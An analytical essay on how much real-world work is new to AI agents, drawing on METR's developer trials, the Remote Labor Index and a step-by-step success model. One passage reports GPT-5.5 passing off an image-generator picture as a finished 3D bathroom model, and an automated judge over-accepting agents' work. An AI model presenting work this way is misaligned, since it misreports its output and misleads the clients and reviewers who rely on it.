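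A task can be new to a model even when benchmarks cover that type of work well. The classification counts both the Django username bug and the matching bug in a company's private billing code as software development, although only Django's code was in the model's training data. Benchmarks could cover every occupation in proportion to its employment and still leave out the unfamiliar settings where most people work.

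Benchmark coverage is a better guide to whether a kind of task is new to an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence what developers train agents to do, so agents have probably had less practice at work that no benchmark covers. But poor coverage mainly means that nobody knows the agent's pass rate, which could be higher than on code.

### Routine for the worker, new to the model

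Labour economists often divide work into routine and non-routine tasks. A worker can do a routine task, such as basic bookkeeping, by following explicit rules. A non-routine task, such as writing a legal brief, needs judgement or adjustment to circumstances. The division suits older software, which can do only what a programmer has written rules for. But language models learn from examples, so their ability to do a task depends on whether their training data included enough similar work.

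| | Probably familiar to a model | Probably new to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine for the worker | Putting a list of references into a standard format | Closing the monthly accounts in a company's own billing system |
| Non-routine for the worker | Drafting a wedding speech | Settling a dispute with a customer over an unwritten agreement |

A forecaster who treated non-routine work as novel would get two of these four cases wrong.

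O*NET's ratings have similar problems. One rates how important it is in an occupation to repeat the same physical or mental activities, but very repetitive work can still happen entirely in software the model wasn't trained on. Repetition does make it more worthwhile to reduce that novelty by writing instructions. If a clerk enters the same kind of invoice 1,000 times a year, the agent can use one page of instructions every time. For a task that comes up once, writing the page may take longer than doing the work.

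Another O*NET rating covers thinking creatively, which includes developing new ideas, systems and products. This is closer to the novelty of the output than of the task. A designer who draws a logo makes something new, but models have trained on enormous numbers of logos. Both ratings also describe whole occupations, so a forecaster can't use them to identify which of a designer's tasks on a given day would be unfamiliar to an agent.

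Work logs are more promising because they record individual tasks. Epoch AI analysed accepted code changes in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. These ratings measure effort, not how much of the work was new. A similar analysis could ask whether each change needed an unfamiliar method, although the raters would have to guess what other models had trained on.

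The share of real work that is new also depends heavily on the level at which novelty is measured. For a programmer at a company with private code, close to 100% of tasks are new instances in a setting the model hasn't seen. Yet most of them may be ordinary bug fixes and small features, so fewer than 10% could be new kinds of task. A forecaster who combined the figure near 100% with a pass rate measured on new kinds of task would greatly underestimate what the agent can do.

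### Developers in their own repositories

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of how AI tools affect the work of experienced programmers who have much more knowledge of a job than the tools have. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

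Each developer listed real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 issues, which took an average of two hours each.

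The developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

For issues in the second half of the trial, the developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on issues they rated 4 or 5, and on issues where they could work from memory instead of looking things up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because the groups are small. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change) for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

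The ratings are also a direct estimate of novelty, though for the worker rather than the model. The researchers split the issues at a rating of 3 because that made the two groups roughly equal, so even after five years in the same repository, the developers rated about half of their issues 3 or below. An experienced person's job can still include a lot of work that isn't fully familiar to them.

AI can slow developers down more on familiar issues without performing worse on them, because developers are faster at those issues on their own. Suppose AI performs equally well on two issues, and a developer using it needs 90 minutes for each. Without AI, the developer would need 60 minutes for the familiar issue and 120 for the unfamiliar one. Using AI therefore makes the familiar issue take 50% longer and the unfamiliar one take 25% less time.

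The code may not have been new to the AI either. The repositories were public and popular, with an average of 23,000 stars (bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub), so the Claude models had probably trained on some of them. According to the developers, the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer said the AI lacked information about which data the code would have to handle, and so couldn't recognize that a strange-looking line had to stay to support older versions. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who makes changes in the wrong places. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

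The repositories were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and developers reported that the AI did worse in bigger, more complex code. So the trial can't separate the effect of missing context from the effect of size, and neither is the same as code being absent from the training data.

In an earlier trial, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a simple web server in JavaScript. Becker and colleagues point out that models have probably trained on a lot of similar code. Comparing the two trials suggests that AI helps most when the task is familiar to the model and the person has no special advantage. But the web server was also a small, self-contained project with automatic tests, so familiarity can't be the only reason for the speedup.

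### What the follow-up changed

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. In this trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. Some of these repositories were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup within a year.

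METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they did other work while an agent ran.

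Holding back tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten, AI saves 20% of the time. If the developer leaves out two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 12.5%.

This also makes such trials a poor guide to how much of developers' work is new. Developers are most likely to hold back the tasks that AI does well, which are probably often the ones most familiar to the model. The remaining tasks would then seem newer than the developers' ordinary work.

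*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently predict, to some extent, where AI would help. If so, the tasks they held back probably included many on which it would have helped more than average.

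People's own estimates of AI's benefit are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI tools had made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that the factor for value had been 1.3 in March 2025. The first trial was running then, and its developers believed AI was helping them while it slowed them down. The survey covered other people and other kinds of work, so 1.3 may be right for them, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on it.

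### Freelance projects

A forecaster who can test agents on a fair sample of a job doesn't need to know how much of the job is new, because the sample already contains the right mix of familiar and novel work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this than most benchmarks. It collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

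The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with what the freelancer delivered, and the agent succeeds if a majority think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
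|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In 13 months, the share of projects the best agent completed rose from about one in 40 to two in five.

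Part of the rise by July came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The center found that this review improved results but didn't publish scores without it.

The model is unlikely to have succeeded by memorizing the projects, because 230 of the 240 are private and none of the descriptions can be found online. Every project is therefore a new instance for the model, with client files it hasn't seen. Practice on similar work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score, and Anthropic describes the newer model as its best for designing objects and making animations, which is much of what the index tests. Fable 5.2 also scored 73.4% on a chart-reading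 test, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and completed only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2, so reading charts well isn't enough.

The agents' failures don't show how much of the work was new to them. When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the early failures, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. An unfamiliar program could cause that, but so could carelessness or an inability to check a video.

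The few early successes were mostly creative projects, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects, which is the opposite of what O*NET's rating for creative thinking would have suggested. Models' training data includes many examples of such work, and an agent can often produce it in one step.

The index also leaves out work that may be more novel. It excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also requires each brief and its files to contain everything needed for the project, but an employee's instructions are rarely that complete. The developers in METR's trial relied on years of unrecorded knowledge, while a freelancer often starts with little more than the brief. A score of 41.3% on these projects could therefore overstate how well an agent would do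 in a permanent job in the same field.

Tests based on the work of Epoch AI's staff include more of this missing context. One published in October 2026 used six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to find background information themselves, as staff would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting about 65% of the requirements on average. Yet an agent can do most of a project correctly without producing something its employer would use, and no model in Hong's later test met the standard for an employee.

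### When one step can spoil the project

Long projects magnify small differences in novelty. Suppose a project has n steps, of which m are novel, and it succeeds only if every step does. If the agent completes each familiar step with probability p_f and each novel step with probability p_n, and its errors are independent, then

chance of completing the project = p_f^(n − m) × p_n^m

Suppose an agent is given a ten-step project, such as moving a billing system to another country's tax rules. It completes 98% of familiar steps, such as finding the code that calculates tax, and 80% of novel ones, such as working out how an unusual exemption applies to existing contracts.

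| Novel steps out of ten | Average success per step | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 | 96% | 67% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |
| 3 | 93% | 44% |
| 4 | 91% | 36% |

On a benchmark that tested each step separately, the agent would score 96% if one step in ten were novel and 91% if four were. That 5-point drop corresponds to a 30-point drop in the chance of completing the whole project. A forecaster who slightly misjudges the share of novel steps could therefore badly misjudge whether agents can complete whole projects.

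Changing a single step from familiar to novel lowers the chance of completion from 82% to 67%. Adding ten more familiar steps lowers it by the same amount, since 0.98^20 is also 67%.

This may help explain an odd result from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. Digital art can take a person hours and an agent minutes, but the agents still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. If a project's result depends mainly on a few steps that the agent does badly, the project's length will be a poor guide to whether the agent can complete it. But those steps needn't be novel. An agent that can't hear music accurately will fail to transcribe it however many scores it has trained on.

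The number of steps does seem to matter on agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a language model divide records of agents' work into steps, each with its own goal. Success fell sharply as the number of steps grew, even in software engineering, where agents generally do best. These results fit the formula better than the freelance results do, probably because steps in software tasks are more alike.

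The formula can also be too pessimistic, because errors are often related. All four novel steps in the billing project might depend on understanding the same tax exemption. If the agent has an 80% chance of understanding it, and gets all four steps right whenever it does, the chance of completing the project is 0.98^6 × 0.8, or 71%, instead of 36%. So the number of new things to learn matters more than the number of steps that involve them.

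### Retries, documentation and human help

Few companies would give an agent only one attempt at such a project, without documentation or supervision. The next table shows how much each kind of help could improve the result under the same assumptions.

| Help | One novel step | Four novel steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 36% |
| Documentation raises success on novel steps to 90% | 75% | 58% |
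| A second attempt repairs half of all failed steps | 82% | 62% |
| Every failure leads to one fresh attempt | 96% | 85% |
| A person does the novel steps without errors | 83% | 89% |

The fourth row assumes that the agent notices every failure and that its second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first. That is plausible if the agent mistyped a command and a test caught the mistake. If it failed because it doesn't know about a tax exemption, it will probably make the same error again, so the third row is more realistic for novel steps.

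Noticing the failure can be hard too. In one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and unfinished, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the automated judge accepted were therefore not good enough. An agent that relied on such a judge would often stop before its work was good enough.

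Documentation helps most when someone knows what the agent is missing. A company can write down its invoice format in a few minutes. But one developer in METR's trial found it very hard to explain to the AI which old data the code still had to support. People may not realise they rely on such knowledge until the agent gets something wrong. Documentation would then help little on the first project of its kind, but could help much more on later ones.

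Human comments don't always fix the work either. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data, then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new errors appeared, and the researcher decided it would be easier to start again. Newer models may respond better to comments. Even so, the time a person spends reviewing and correcting the work reduces the time the agent saves. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what the AI produced.

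Having a person do the novel steps is more reliable, if someone can identify those steps beforehand. In the last row of the table, the project with four novel steps is more likely to succeed than the project with one, because the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. But the person does 40% of the steps instead of 10%, and those steps may take most of the time.

This division of labour changes the work people do. Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If AI took over the preparation, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Suppose a job consists of six hours of familiar work and four hours of novel work, and agents take over five of the familiar hours. Novel work then makes up four of the remaining five hours, so its share of people's work rises from 40% to 80%. A forecaster who measured only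 people's hours would conclude that the job had become much newer to AI, although its tasks had not changed.
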